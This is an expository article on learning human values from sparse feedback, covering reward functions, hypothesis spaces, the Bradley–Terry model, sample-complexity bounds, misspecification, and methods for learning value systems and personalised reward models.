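# Learning human values from little feedback with a restricted set of hypotheses

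## Values, hypotheses and feedback

Value learning is the attempt to build artificial systems that infer what people want from what they do and say. The usual alternative is for a designer to write a rule that scores every outcome, but such rules are hard to get right even for familiar tasks. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver has to balance distance from the car ahead, the curb and pedestrians, as well as speed and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Both researchers could drive, but neither believed he could confidently specify how much weight to give each factor. Learning from people avoids this problem, but each answer or demonstration takes somebody's time, so the evidence is usually thin, and a system can learn from it only by limiting beforehand which values it thinks the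 person might have.

For example, an assistant might plan meals for one person. Its designer assumes that people choose meals based on either health or price, and builds the assistant to find out which matters to this person. The assistant proposes dishes and adjusts its plans based on the person's reactions.

### Rewards, features and value systems

A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome or course of action a number for how good it is. For the assistant, an outcome is a dish or a week's menu, and for a robot arm it is a whole movement. Learning such a rule has an advantage over memorising which dishes the person approved of, because the rule also scores dishes nobody has asked about.

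That advantage disappears if the rule may be anything at all. If any number can go with any dish, an answer about soup carries no information about curry. Most methods therefore build the reward out of *features*, measurable aspects of an outcome such as its price, and the commonest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

R(x) = w · φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

Here x is the outcome, φ(x) is the list of its feature values, and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The designer supplies φ and the system learns w. In Abbeel and Ng's driving case, the features include whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. The assistant has two features, a health score and a cheapness score.

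Once φ is fixed, two outcomes with the same feature values get the same reward, whatever the weights. If an omelette made with eggs from caged hens matches a free-range omelette in nutrition and price, every reward function the assistant can represent scores them equally, and no amount of feedback will change that. The weighted sum also cannot represent conditional preferences, such as caring about price only once a dish is healthy enough, unless the designer adds a feature for the condition. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes the restriction as a trade-off in which the system gives up expressiveness for a learning problem it can solve. The paper adds that learning features from data does not remove this trade-off, since any model could fail to capture some of the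 reasons people act on.

Abbeel and Ng write the reward as R(x) = w · φ(x) + ε(x), where ε(x) is the part the features don't capture. They show that their method, which imitates an expert's demonstrations, falls short of the expert by an amount that grows at most in proportion to the largest value of ε, so missing something minor adds little to the shortfall.

People usually describe what they care about by naming values, such as health, thrift or kindness to animals, rather than features. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) treats such a name as only a label until it has a *grounding*, a rule that says how well an outcome or course of action serves that value. A *value system* is a set of values and the weight a person gives each. Formally, the weights are positive and sum to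 one, so a person might hold health at 0.7 and price at 0.3. The total reward is again a weighted sum, this time of the scores that the groundings produce.

Keeping weights and groundings apart matters because people can differ on either. Two people may both give health a weight of 0.7, but one may take it to mean low salt and the other high protein. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people in a society nearly agree on the groundings and that groups within it differ in their weights. To learn both, their method uses feedback on which of two courses of action a person prefers overall and which better serves each value taken alone.

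### The hypothesis space and its probabilities

The *hypothesis space* is the set of reward functions or value systems that the learner considers possible, and a *candidate* is one member of it. The assistant's hypothesis space has two candidates. "Health" puts all the weight on the health score, and "price" puts all of it on cheapness. A more flexible assistant would have a continuous space containing every mixture of the two, but two candidates are enough to show how the learning works.

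The learner assigns a probability to each candidate. Its probabilities before any feedback form the *prior*, and its probabilities after feedback form the *posterior*. A prior can reflect what is already known about the task. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a uniform prior for a learner that knows nothing. They prefer a prior that favours rewards near zero when most situations probably matter little, and they propose one with peaks at the low and high ends of the reward range for tasks with a few distinct goals.

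Giving a candidate a low prior probability differs from leaving it out of the hypothesis space. Learning multiplies each prior probability by a number that reflects the evidence, so a candidate that starts at one in a million can become much more probable given enough evidence. Leaving a candidate out in effect sets its probability to zero, which no evidence can raise because zero times any number is zero.

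### Comparisons, demonstrations and corrections

Feedback comes in several forms. In a *comparison*, the system shows two options, such as bean stew and chicken nuggets, and the person picks one. In a *demonstration*, the person does the task, for instance by planning a week of meals while the system records the plan. In a *correction*, the system acts and the person changes part of what it did, for instance by replacing Tuesday's burger with soup.

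Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that all of these kinds of feedback can be described as choices from a set of options. The person chooses more or less in line with the reward function the system is trying to learn. A comparison has two explicit options, while the options for a demonstration are implicit and include everything the person could have demonstrated. When somebody pushes a robot arm aside, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and the system has to translate each push into the full movement that would have resulted. A correction can also be treated more simply, as a comparison in which the person preferred the changed plan to the original. Switching a machine off is a choice too, since the person could have left it running.

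Forms of feedback differ in how much they reveal. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which a robot must reach a goal without crossing or dirtying a rug. If a person compares a route over the rug with one around it and prefers the second, the system can eliminate all the reward functions on which crossing the rug is good. The comparison gives no information about the goal, because both routes end there. A demonstration of the best route eliminates more, including the reward functions on which reaching the goal is bad, because the person could have gone elsewhere and did not. However, to learn from a demonstration, the system has to assume which options the person was choosing from, and that assumption may be wrong.

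### From a choice to a probability

People make slips, so one choice cannot strictly prove anything about their values. The learner needs a *feedback model*, an assumption about how a person with given values answers, corrects or demonstrates. The usual one, which goes by the name of the Boltzmann model, makes the probability of a choice rise exponentially with its reward:

P(person chooses c, given R) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′))

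The sum in the denominator runs over all the options c′ the person could have chosen, and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0, the model describes someone who chooses at random. As β grows without limit, it describes someone who always takes the best option, so each choice eliminates every reward function on which another option scores higher.

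Jeon and colleagues give a justification for the exponential. If we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available, the Boltzmann model is the distribution that adds no further assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

With two options, A and B, the formula reduces to

P(A over B) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(A) − R(B)]))

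This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank competitors from paired contests. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. The person picks A 50 per cent of the time when β times the difference is 0, 73 per cent when it is 1, 90 per cent when it is 2.2, and 99 per cent when it is 4.6.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the formula to chess's Elo system, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. The formula predicts almost no mistakes when one option is far better, but real people still make some, so the researchers modified it by assuming a 10 per cent chance that any given answer is random. This limits the probability of picking the better option to 95 per cent.

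When the reward is a weighted sum, doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether someone has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or a weak one and chooses carefully. Bobu and colleagues resolve this by fixing the length of the weight vector, which makes β comparable across candidates.

### One update by hand

Suppose the assistant starts with even odds between "health" and "price". Under its feedback model, whichever candidate is true, the person has a 0.9 probability of picking the option that is better on that feature. This means that β times the difference in reward between the options is about 2.2 for every choice.

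The assistant offers bean stew, which is healthier and dearer, and chicken nuggets, which are cheaper. The person picks the stew. If "health" is true, the probability of that choice was 0.9. If "price" is true the choice was a slip, with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of what happened and then rescales, so that the results add up to one:

P(health, given stew) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9

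The calculation is even shorter using odds. The choice was nine times as probable under one candidate as under the other, so odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1. A later choice of a cheaper, less healthy dish would bring the odds back to even. If one dish had been both healthier and cheaper, choosing it would have had a probability of 0.9 under both candidates, and the odds would not have changed.

Information theory limits how much can be learned from such answers. A *bit* is the amount of information needed to settle a question between two equally likely possibilities, and an answer with two possible values carries at most one bit on average. The answer to the assistant's question carried less than that because the person may answer wrongly. Before the answer, the two candidates were equally likely, so the uncertainty was one bit. Afterwards the odds were 9 to 1, which leaves an uncertainty of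 0.47 bits, so the answer provided about 0.53 bits.

Feedback is *sparse* when it is too limited to single out a reward function without a restriction or a prior. Whether feedback is sparse depends on the hypothesis space as much as on the number of answers. In the simulated robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, a person answered 700 queries. If each query had allowed only two answers, the feedback would have contained at most 700 bits, which is ample for choosing between two candidate reward functions but very little for determining a reward that can vary freely across every situation a robot can meet.

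### From demonstrations to comparisons

Sparse feedback was an obstacle from the beginning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) tried to infer a reward function from observed optimal behaviour, but found that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. For example, a reward function that scores every outcome the same makes all behaviour optimal. They therefore chose a reward function that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead assigned a probability to every reward function, which also let them learn from experts who make mistakes. Later work used comparisons, which people can give even for tasks they could not demonstrate. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used each comparison to remove part of a continuous hypothesis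 space. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues replaced hand-made features with a neural network that learned the reward from comparisons of short video clips.

### A value outside the hypothesis space

The person in the example chose the stew because the nuggets contained chicken, not for their health. They care most about animal welfare when they eat. The assistant has no feature for animal welfare and no candidate that gives it any weight.

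A hypothesis space or feedback model is *misspecified* when it contains no correct description of the person. Bobu and colleagues describe a household robot that carries cups while its user keeps pushing its arm down towards the table. The user wants the cups to stay low, but none of the robot's hypotheses includes distance to the table as something people care about, so none of them explains the pushes. A feedback model is misspecified if, for instance, it treats a person's hasty answers as careful ones.

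An assistant that cannot yet tell "health" from "price" is uncertain, and more answers will help if one of the two is right. For a person who cares about animals, neither is right, so the assistant's set of hypotheses is misspecified. The choice of stew still moved the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of "health", because Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another.

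## How a smaller hypothesis space reduces the feedback needed

The meal-planning assistant has two candidates, so one reliable answer would be enough to choose between them. A designer might instead list ten things a person could care about in a meal, such as salt, protein and price, and treat every combination of them as a candidate. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates, and an eleventh item would double the number. The feedback needed grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

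### Halving the set

Suppose for now that people never answer wrongly, and that the assistant can always find a question on which half of its remaining candidates predict one answer and half the other. Each answer then eliminates half of them. Of 1,024 candidates, 512 remain after one answer, 256 after two, and one after ten. No method can guarantee success with nine questions, because nine two-way answers have only 512 possible combinations, too few to tell 1,024 candidates apart. In general, N candidates take log₂ N questions, rounded up. A million candidates take 20 questions and a trillion take 40.

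If the designer knows that nobody cares about more than three of the ten items, 176 candidates remain and 8 questions are enough. That saves only two questions, but such knowledge saves far more when the list is long. With a thousand items, telling all the combinations apart would take 1,000 questions. If the assistant knows that exactly five items matter, about 8 trillion candidates remain and 43 questions are enough.

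Questions that halve the set do not always exist. Suppose the person likes exactly one of 1,024 dishes, so there is one candidate for each dish, and the assistant can ask about only one dish at a time. Each "no" eliminates only one candidate, so the search may take 1,023 questions. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, gives conditions under which a system that always asks the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly needs at most a constant multiple of log₂ N questions for N candidates.

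### Allowing for slips

Now suppose that 10 per cent of answers are wrong. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, the most bits an answer can carry on average is

I(p) = 1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.1, this comes to 0.531 bits, the same amount that choosing stew over nuggets provided. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely candidates takes 10 bits, and 10 / 0.531 = 18.8, so the assistant needs at least 19 answers instead of 10. It needs more if its questions split the candidates unevenly.

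Being nearly sure of the result costs extra. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, calculate how many comparisons it takes to find an item's place in a sorted list of n items, with a probability δ of getting it wrong:

(1 − δ) log₂ n / I(p) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / [(1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)]

This leaves out a correction factor that approaches one as the list grows. The first term is the number of comparisons needed to gather the information, and the second is the number needed to confirm it. The second term's denominator contains the average amount by which one answer shifts the log-odds towards the truth. For 1,024 items, 10 per cent wrong answers and δ = 0.001, the terms are about 19 and 8, for a total of about 27 comparisons.

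A simpler way to deal with slips is to ask every question several times and go with the majority. If the assistant asks each of its ten questions seven times, the chance that any of the ten majorities is wrong is about 2.7 per cent, but this takes 70 answers. Nowak shows that updating the candidates' probabilities after each answer and then going on to the next question needs fewer answers. Under suitable conditions the number is proportional to log(N/δ), while the bound for repeated questions has an additional logarithmic factor. Both methods assume that slips are independent, so asking again doesn't help if somebody misreads a question the same way every time.

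### When the system does not choose the questions

An assistant may have to learn from whatever choices come up in daily life. Suppose these choices are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the person answers without mistakes, and one candidate in the hypothesis space H is correct. The assistant keeps every candidate that has predicted all the answers so far.

Call a candidate bad if it would mispredict more than a fraction ε of all answers. It predicts one random answer correctly with a probability below 1 − ε, and n in a row with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the probability that even one of them survives is at most |H| e^(−εn). Setting this to be no more than δ and solving for n gives

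n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 199 answers for 2¹⁰ candidates and 615 for 2⁴⁰, so it only about triples when there are a billion times as many candidates.

Random questions take 199 answers, compared with 10 for halving, partly because the remaining candidates often all agree on a random question. The guarantee is also weaker. With 95 per cent probability, every surviving candidate will mispredict at most 5 per cent of further answers, provided that the questions come from the same distribution. A surviving candidate may still be the wrong one. If the meatless dish in a canteen is always the healthy one, "health" would survive as a candidate for a person who cares only about animals, but it would mispredict that person's choices once the canteen started serving healthy chicken.

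### From counting candidates to counting weights

Most reward functions in use have weights that vary continuously, so |H| is infinite and the bound gives no finite number. But most members of a continuous set are near copies of one another, since moving a weight from 0.700 to 0.701 changes hardly any predictions. If each of d weights has m levels that make a noticeable difference, there are in effect mᵈ candidates, and the logarithm of the number of candidates is d ln m. With ten levels, each weight adds 2.3 to the logarithm. The *covering number* makes this idea precise. It is the fewest candidates needed for every member of the set to be close to one of them. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) notes that for linear preference models, the logarithm of the covering number scales with the number of features, apart from logarithmic factors.

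Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound for this case. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that people answer comparisons according to the Bradley–Terry model. The system picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable. If the comparisons vary every feature, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the weights is at most

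C √[(d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ² n)]

where C is a constant. For a given error, n has to grow in proportion to d + ln(1/δ), so d now stands where ln|H| stood before. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many answers. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the order √(d/n) on how far the resulting choices fall short of the best ones, so in the worst case no cleverer method can escape the dependence on d.

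The quantity γ depends on how large rewards can be. The value of 1/γ² is about 26 when rewards lie between −1 and 1, and about 490 when they lie between −3 and 3. When two dishes differ greatly in reward, people's choices between them are almost certain, so the system learns which dish is better but very little about how much better.

This bound also measures error only along the feature differences that people saw. If both dishes in every comparison cost the same, the estimated weight on price could be anything without affecting the measured error. Accurate predictions of past comparisons therefore don't guarantee good decisions. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which a system that takes the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many answers it has. A cautious version scores actions by the lowest reward still compatible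 with the answers, and its loss shrinks as 1/√n.

Coverage matters in a similar way when the aim is only to rank options correctly. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the number of answers needed depends on the margin between the options and on how well the comparisons connect them. If people compare soups only with soups and curries only with curries, and the two share no features, it is impossible to learn from their answers how a soup ranks against a curry, no matter how many answers they give.

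A restriction can also reduce the feedback needed even when no one knows beforehand which features to drop. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) covers the case where people give weight to only k of the d features and the system isn't told which. The best achievable squared error then falls from the order of d/n to the order of k ln(d/k)/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 5, the numerator drops from 1,000 to about 26. The logarithm appears because the system still has to find out which features matter, as in the example of five items out of a thousand.

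Trying every possible set of k features is impractical, so Yao and colleagues also analyse a method that adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. This pushes most weights to zero, and under an extra condition on the comparisons it comes close to the best rate. They tested it on reward models, which score a language model's responses by how well people would like them. When they trained only the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on top of 2,048 fixed features, the penalty improved the accuracy of predicted preferences by at least 3 per cent. The gain was 0.9 per cent when they trained the whole network, which can change its features during training. These gains were much smaller than the rates alone might suggest.

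Other recent results extend the theory to richer hypothesis sets. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) gives a bound polynomial in d for learning several rewards at once, as a system must when it learns groundings for several values. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) covers reward functions that need not be weighted sums, and concludes that learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as observing the rewards directly.

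### What the restriction costs

The bounds so far assume that the set contains a correct candidate. For the person who cares about animals it does not, and eliminating candidates then goes wrong, since every candidate eventually mispredicts something and the least bad one may be the first to go. A sensible alternative is to count each candidate's mispredictions and choose the one with the fewest. The error of the chosen candidate has two parts:

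error of the chosen candidate = error of the best candidate in H + (error of the chosen candidate − error of the best)

The learner's error has two parts, which statisticians call *approximation error* and *estimation error*. Approximation error comes from the hypotheses the designer left out of the set, and more feedback cannot reduce it. Estimation error comes from picking the wrong hypothesis within the set, and it shrinks as feedback accumulates. Removing hypotheses can raise approximation error but never lower it, and it makes picking the wrong hypothesis within the set less likely.

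To put a limit on the estimation error, start with a single candidate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, its error rate on n random answers differs from its true error rate by more than t with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nt²). For all the candidates together, the probability that any of them is off by more than t is at most 2|H| e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives t = √[ln(2|H|/δ) / 2n]. In the worst case the chosen candidate looks better than it is by t and the best candidate looks worse than it is by t, so the estimation error is at most

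2 √[ln(2|H|/δ) / 2n]

Compare a set of 16 candidates, the best of which errs 10 per cent of the time, with a set of 2²⁰ candidates, the best of which never errs. With δ = 0.05, adding the two parts gives these limits on the total error:

| Answers | 16 candidates, best errs 10% | 2²⁰ candidates, best never errs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 35% | 42% |
| 543 | 25% | 25% |
| 2,000 | 18% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 14% | 6% |

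The small set has the better guarantee until the person has given about 543 answers, after which the large set does. The guarantee for the small set never falls below 10 per cent, however many answers the person gives.

These worst-case guarantees hold for any sets of these sizes and any distribution of questions, so a real system will usually do better than its guarantee, and the point at which the larger set starts to do better may be far from 543 answers. That point also depends on which theorem we use. If we knew that the large set contained a perfect candidate and that people never answered by mistake, we could use the earlier elimination bound, which limits the error to 5 per cent after only 338 answers, when the guarantee for the small set still allows an error of about 30 per cent. The figure of 543 applies when we don't know whether any candidate is perfect, which is the normal situation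 with human values.

A system that chooses its own questions runs an additional risk if no candidate is correct, because it may stop asking the questions that would reveal the best one. Nowak suggests a safeguard that splits the questions into three equal parts. The system uses one part for questions it chooses and another for random questions, and obtains a candidate from each. It uses the last part to choose between these two candidates, by asking random questions on which they disagree. With n questions in total, the expected error of the chosen candidate is at most √(3/n) above that of the better one. For 300 questions, this limit is 10 percentage points.

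As early as 1982, Utgoff and Mitchell pointed out in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* that a program restricted to a fixed language for describing concepts may be unable to describe some concepts, and therefore unable to learn them. They proposed a framework in which programs extend their own language.

### Why a learner cannot consider everything

A designer could avoid the risk of leaving candidates out by including all of them, but the assistant would then learn nothing about comparisons the person has not answered. Suppose there are 20 possible comparisons between dishes, and the assistant considers every possible pattern of answers, which makes 2²⁰ candidates. Once the person has answered 15 comparisons, 32 patterns still fit. On each of the five remaining comparisons, 16 of these patterns predict one choice and 16 predict the other, so the assistant has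 no reason to expect either choice and can learn the answer only by asking.

With 1,000 possible comparisons, the unrestricted set has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ members, and the elimination bound at ε = δ = 0.05 is 13,923 random answers, many more than the 1,000 needed to ask every question once. If the candidates are instead the 1,024 combinations of ten concerns, the bound is 199 answers, which leaves at least 801 comparisons for the assistant to predict.

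Mitchell (1980) argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that a learner without bias has no grounds for a prediction about a new case, because for every hypothesis that fits the observed examples, another fits them equally well and predicts the opposite. He defined *bias* as any reason to choose one generalisation over another besides its agreement with those examples. A value learner therefore needs some bias in this sense, and its designer has to choose which one.

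### Favouring candidates without excluding the rest

A bias against a candidate can be a *hard* restriction, which removes it, or a *soft* one, which gives it a low prior probability. For soft restrictions, the elimination bound uses ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln|H|, where P(h) is the prior probability of candidate h. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains that the two versions of the bound coincide when all the candidates have the same prior, because P(h) is then 1/|H|. When the priors differ, a candidate with a high prior needs about as few answers as it would in a small set, even if the space contains millions of others.

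Suppose the designer can list 2²⁰ candidates but finds only 16 plausible. With a hard restriction to those 16, the bound is 116 answers at ε = δ = 0.05, provided the correct candidate is among them. A soft restriction keeps every candidate, dividing half of the prior probability equally among the 16 and the other half equally among the rest. The bound is then 130 answers if the correct candidate is one of the 16 and 352 if it is one of the others, compared with 338 for a uniform prior over the whole set. The soft restriction therefore adds 14 answers relative to the hard restriction if the designer's guess is right, and 14 relative to the uniform prior if it is wrong, but it keeps the correct candidate available in both cases.

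Evidence can overturn a low prior fairly quickly if the questions separate the candidates well, but it cannot raise a prior of zero. If 10 per cent of answers are slips, each answer that fits a candidate but not the favourite multiplies the candidate's odds against the favourite by nine. A candidate that starts at one to a million therefore overtakes the favourite after seven such answers, since 9⁷ is about 4.8 million.

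Wilson (2025) concludes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that hard restrictions on the hypothesis space are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. He recommends a flexible space with a preference for simple solutions. In one demonstration, a 15th-order polynomial with a heavier penalty on higher-order terms did as well as or better than both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one at every data set size he tested. He also cites neural networks with a soft preference for symmetry. These often matched networks with built-in symmetry when the data were symmetric, and did much better when the symmetry was only approximate. The penalty that Yao and colleagues put on weights is also a soft restriction, since it favours zero but lets a weight grow if enough answers support it.

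Wilson's case is persuasive where a flexible set of hypotheses is easy to write down, as it is for polynomials, whose higher-order terms are all powers of the same measured quantity. But someone has to think of each feature of a reward function and find a way to measure it, and a prior can assign probability only to the reward functions that those features can express. The assistant measures only health and price, so even a prior that gives some weight to every possible mixture of the two gives none to animal welfare.

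## Where restricted sets of values come from

The meal-planning assistant considers only health and price because its designer chose those two features. A designer can also start from a list of named values, extract common patterns from many people's choices, infer principles stated in ordinary language, or rely on what a language model has learned from text. Each approach limits what the assistant can learn about a person, but they differ in how much feedback they need and which values they leave out.

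### Features chosen by a designer

When a designer picks the features, the person's feedback has to settle only the weights. This takes very few answers if people can say exactly how strongly they prefer one option to another. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with p features it is enough to compare p + 1 well-chosen options. Let y be the strength of the preference for A over B, on a scale from 0 to 1. If y follows the Bradley–Terry formula, then

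ln[y / (1 − y)] = R(A) − R(B) = w · [φ(A) − φ(B)]

Each comparison therefore gives one linear equation for the weights, and p + 1 options with sufficiently varied features give p independent equations.

The assistant compares menus on two features, health and cheapness, so three menus are enough to find the weight on each. Suppose menu A is two points healthier than menu C at the same price, and menu B is two points cheaper than C and equally healthy. If the person prefers A to C with strength 0.88, the log-odds are 2 and the weight on health is 1. If they prefer B to C with strength 0.73, the log-odds are 1 and the weight on cheapness is 0.5.

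Nobody can report preferences that precisely. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could rate each option on a scale, and the system would calculate y from the ratings. If people only say which option they prefer, the system needs many more answers, as the bounds for weighted sums show.

Designers also choose features for reward models built on neural networks. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people had picked the better of two responses to the same conversation. They scored the models by ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation of chosen from rejected responses. Models that read only the text stayed below 0.74. They then added four measurements: the length of the response, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was, and how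 closely its meaning matched the prompt. With these, the best model reached 0.84.

A feature can improve predictions even if people don't value it. If people often choose longer responses because these contain more information, a positive weight on length will also reward padding. Oprea and Bâra raise this concern about reward models in general.

As with the two omelettes, the reward cannot reflect anything the features don't measure. But this limit is easy to see because the designer can show people the list of features and ask what is missing.

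### Named values with learned meanings

Many values have no obvious measurement. For example, it is hard to write a formula for how professionally a firefighter behaves. In two papers, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore fix only the names of the values and learn each value's grounding from comparisons. They then learn weights for individuals in one paper and for groups in the other.

The weights mean little unless we know the scales of the scores the groundings produce. In an example from the paper on individuals, a short route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway route −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway even though it is less efficient.

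The method first learns the groundings. Experts compare courses of action on one value at a time and indicate how much better one serves that value than another. The method then trains a neural network for each value, adjusting the network's scores until the Bradley–Terry formula reproduces the experts' answers.

The system then learns a person's weights from their behaviour. It starts with arbitrary weights and calculates how often somebody with those weights would take each action in each situation. It then adjusts the weights to bring these frequencies closer to the person's own, and repeats this until the two match.

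The researchers tested this on simulated agents in two settings. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise weighs professionalism against "proximity", which here means saving as many lives as possible whatever the danger. In Roadworld, drivers cross a 714-segment part of Shanghai's road network and weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The researchers learned the groundings from datasets of 10,000 comparisons in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld.

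In Firefighters, the recovered weights were within 0.002 of the true ones, and the learned value systems correctly ranked more than 99 per cent of random pairs of courses of action. However, the system had access to each agent's complete *policy*, the rule that determines how it acts in every situation, which is much more than a real person's behaviour would reveal.

### Different weights, same routes

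One simulated driver in Roadworld gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The system learned weights of 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, averaged over ten runs, which wrongly imply that the driver cares somewhat about the environment. The true and learned weights still lead to the same routes from every starting point, apart from ties between equally good routes.

This happens because roads that save time in Roadworld tend to save fuel too. Some weight can therefore move from efficiency to sustainability without changing which route is best. Once the behaviour matches, the algorithm gets no signal to adjust the weights further, even if they are wrong.

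The hypothesis space contained the correct weights, but the driver's behaviour did not contain the information needed to single them out. More demonstrations would not have helped, because the system already had the driver's complete policy.

The error is harmless if the system only has to recommend routes on this network. But the learned weights don't accurately describe what the driver cares about, and they are unreliable where time and fuel are no longer correlated. For example, if two routes are equally comfortable but one is faster and the other uses less fuel, the driver would always take the faster one. The learned weights rank the slower one higher whenever, on the paper's scales, it saves more than about three times as much fuel as it loses in time (0.447 / 0.148 ≈ 3.0).

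Comparing pairs of routes can reveal differences between the true and learned value systems that the driver's own routes do not. The researchers also tested the learned weights on random pairs of routes, including poor ones that no driver would choose. The two value systems agreed on 95.0 per cent of these pairs, the lowest figure among the ten simulated drivers. The driver's preference on any of the remaining pairs would have counted against the learned weights.

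### Groups with shared weights

In their paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn one set of weights for each group of similar people. Their method assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices, then refits the weights and the shared groundings, and repeats both steps. If two groups' weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value, the method moves the smaller group's members into the larger group. It also learns a policy for each group and asks people about the courses of action it tries while learning.

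In one test, 15 simulated firefighters held five value systems. The method sorted them into four or five groups and predicted 96.8 per cent of their choices on average. In another test, 28 simulated drivers held 14 value systems that combined achievement, safety and comfort. The method sorted them into four to six groups and predicted 90.8 per cent of their choices. Many drivers therefore shared a group with drivers who held different values.

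The method used a lot of feedback. According to the settings in the paper's supplement, it queried the firefighters every 500 time steps for 200,000 steps, each time asking 11 of the 15 about 300 pairs of courses of action each. Each firefighter therefore compared about 88,000 pairs on average, giving an overall preference and a judgement on each value for every pair. The researchers acknowledge that real applications will have to use fewer queries.

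Both papers rely on shared groundings. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that a multicultural society may not have them. If a driver thinks "comfort" means quiet streets while most people think it means slow driving, the system can only learn how much weight the driver gives to slow driving. The weights also cannot be negative, so the system cannot represent someone who opposes one of the listed values. If nobody put animal welfare on the list, the system cannot learn that a person cares about it.

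### Components learned from many people

A system can also learn from other people's choices which differences between people matter. Suppose thousands of people have compared dishes. Certain patterns will recur, for instance if people who avoid one spicy dish usually avoid the others. The system looks for a small number of *components* that account for these patterns, and describes each person i by a weight on every component:

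Rᵢ(x) = λᵢ₁φ₁(x) + λᵢ₂φ₂(x) + … + λᵢⱼφⱼ(x)

This is the same weighted sum as before, except that the system learns the components φ from earlier users instead of getting them from a designer. It then keeps φ fixed, so a new person's answers only have to determine the j weights.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to adapt a language model's responses to individual users. Its method, PReF, starts with a table of which responses each person preferred. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in the table. PReF uses these patterns as a starting point, then adjusts the components and everyone's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

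The resulting components may not correspond to values that people would recognise. If we replace two components with their sum and their difference, and adjust everyone's weights to match, all the predictions stay the same, so we cannot tell from people's choices which version is right. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label their components from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and it produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". Such labels can help people understand a component, but they are another model's interpretation of it.

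*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. The components were learned from 643 people, and another 643 were treated as new users. LoRe predicted 71.0 per cent of the new users' other choices after an average of 3.87 comparisons from each, while a single reward model for everyone predicted 61.0 per cent. A rival method, PAL, predicted 70.8 per cent of choices for people in its training data but only 59.0 per cent for new users.

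LoRe's advantage over a single model was smaller for people who had rated summaries of Reddit posts. With 50 comparisons from each new rater and 100 examples from each of the 20 earlier raters, LoRe reached 66.2 per cent and the single model 60.0 per cent. With 150 examples from each earlier rater, the figures were 66.7 and 64.3 per cent. At least in this test, more data from other people removed much of the benefit of personal weights.

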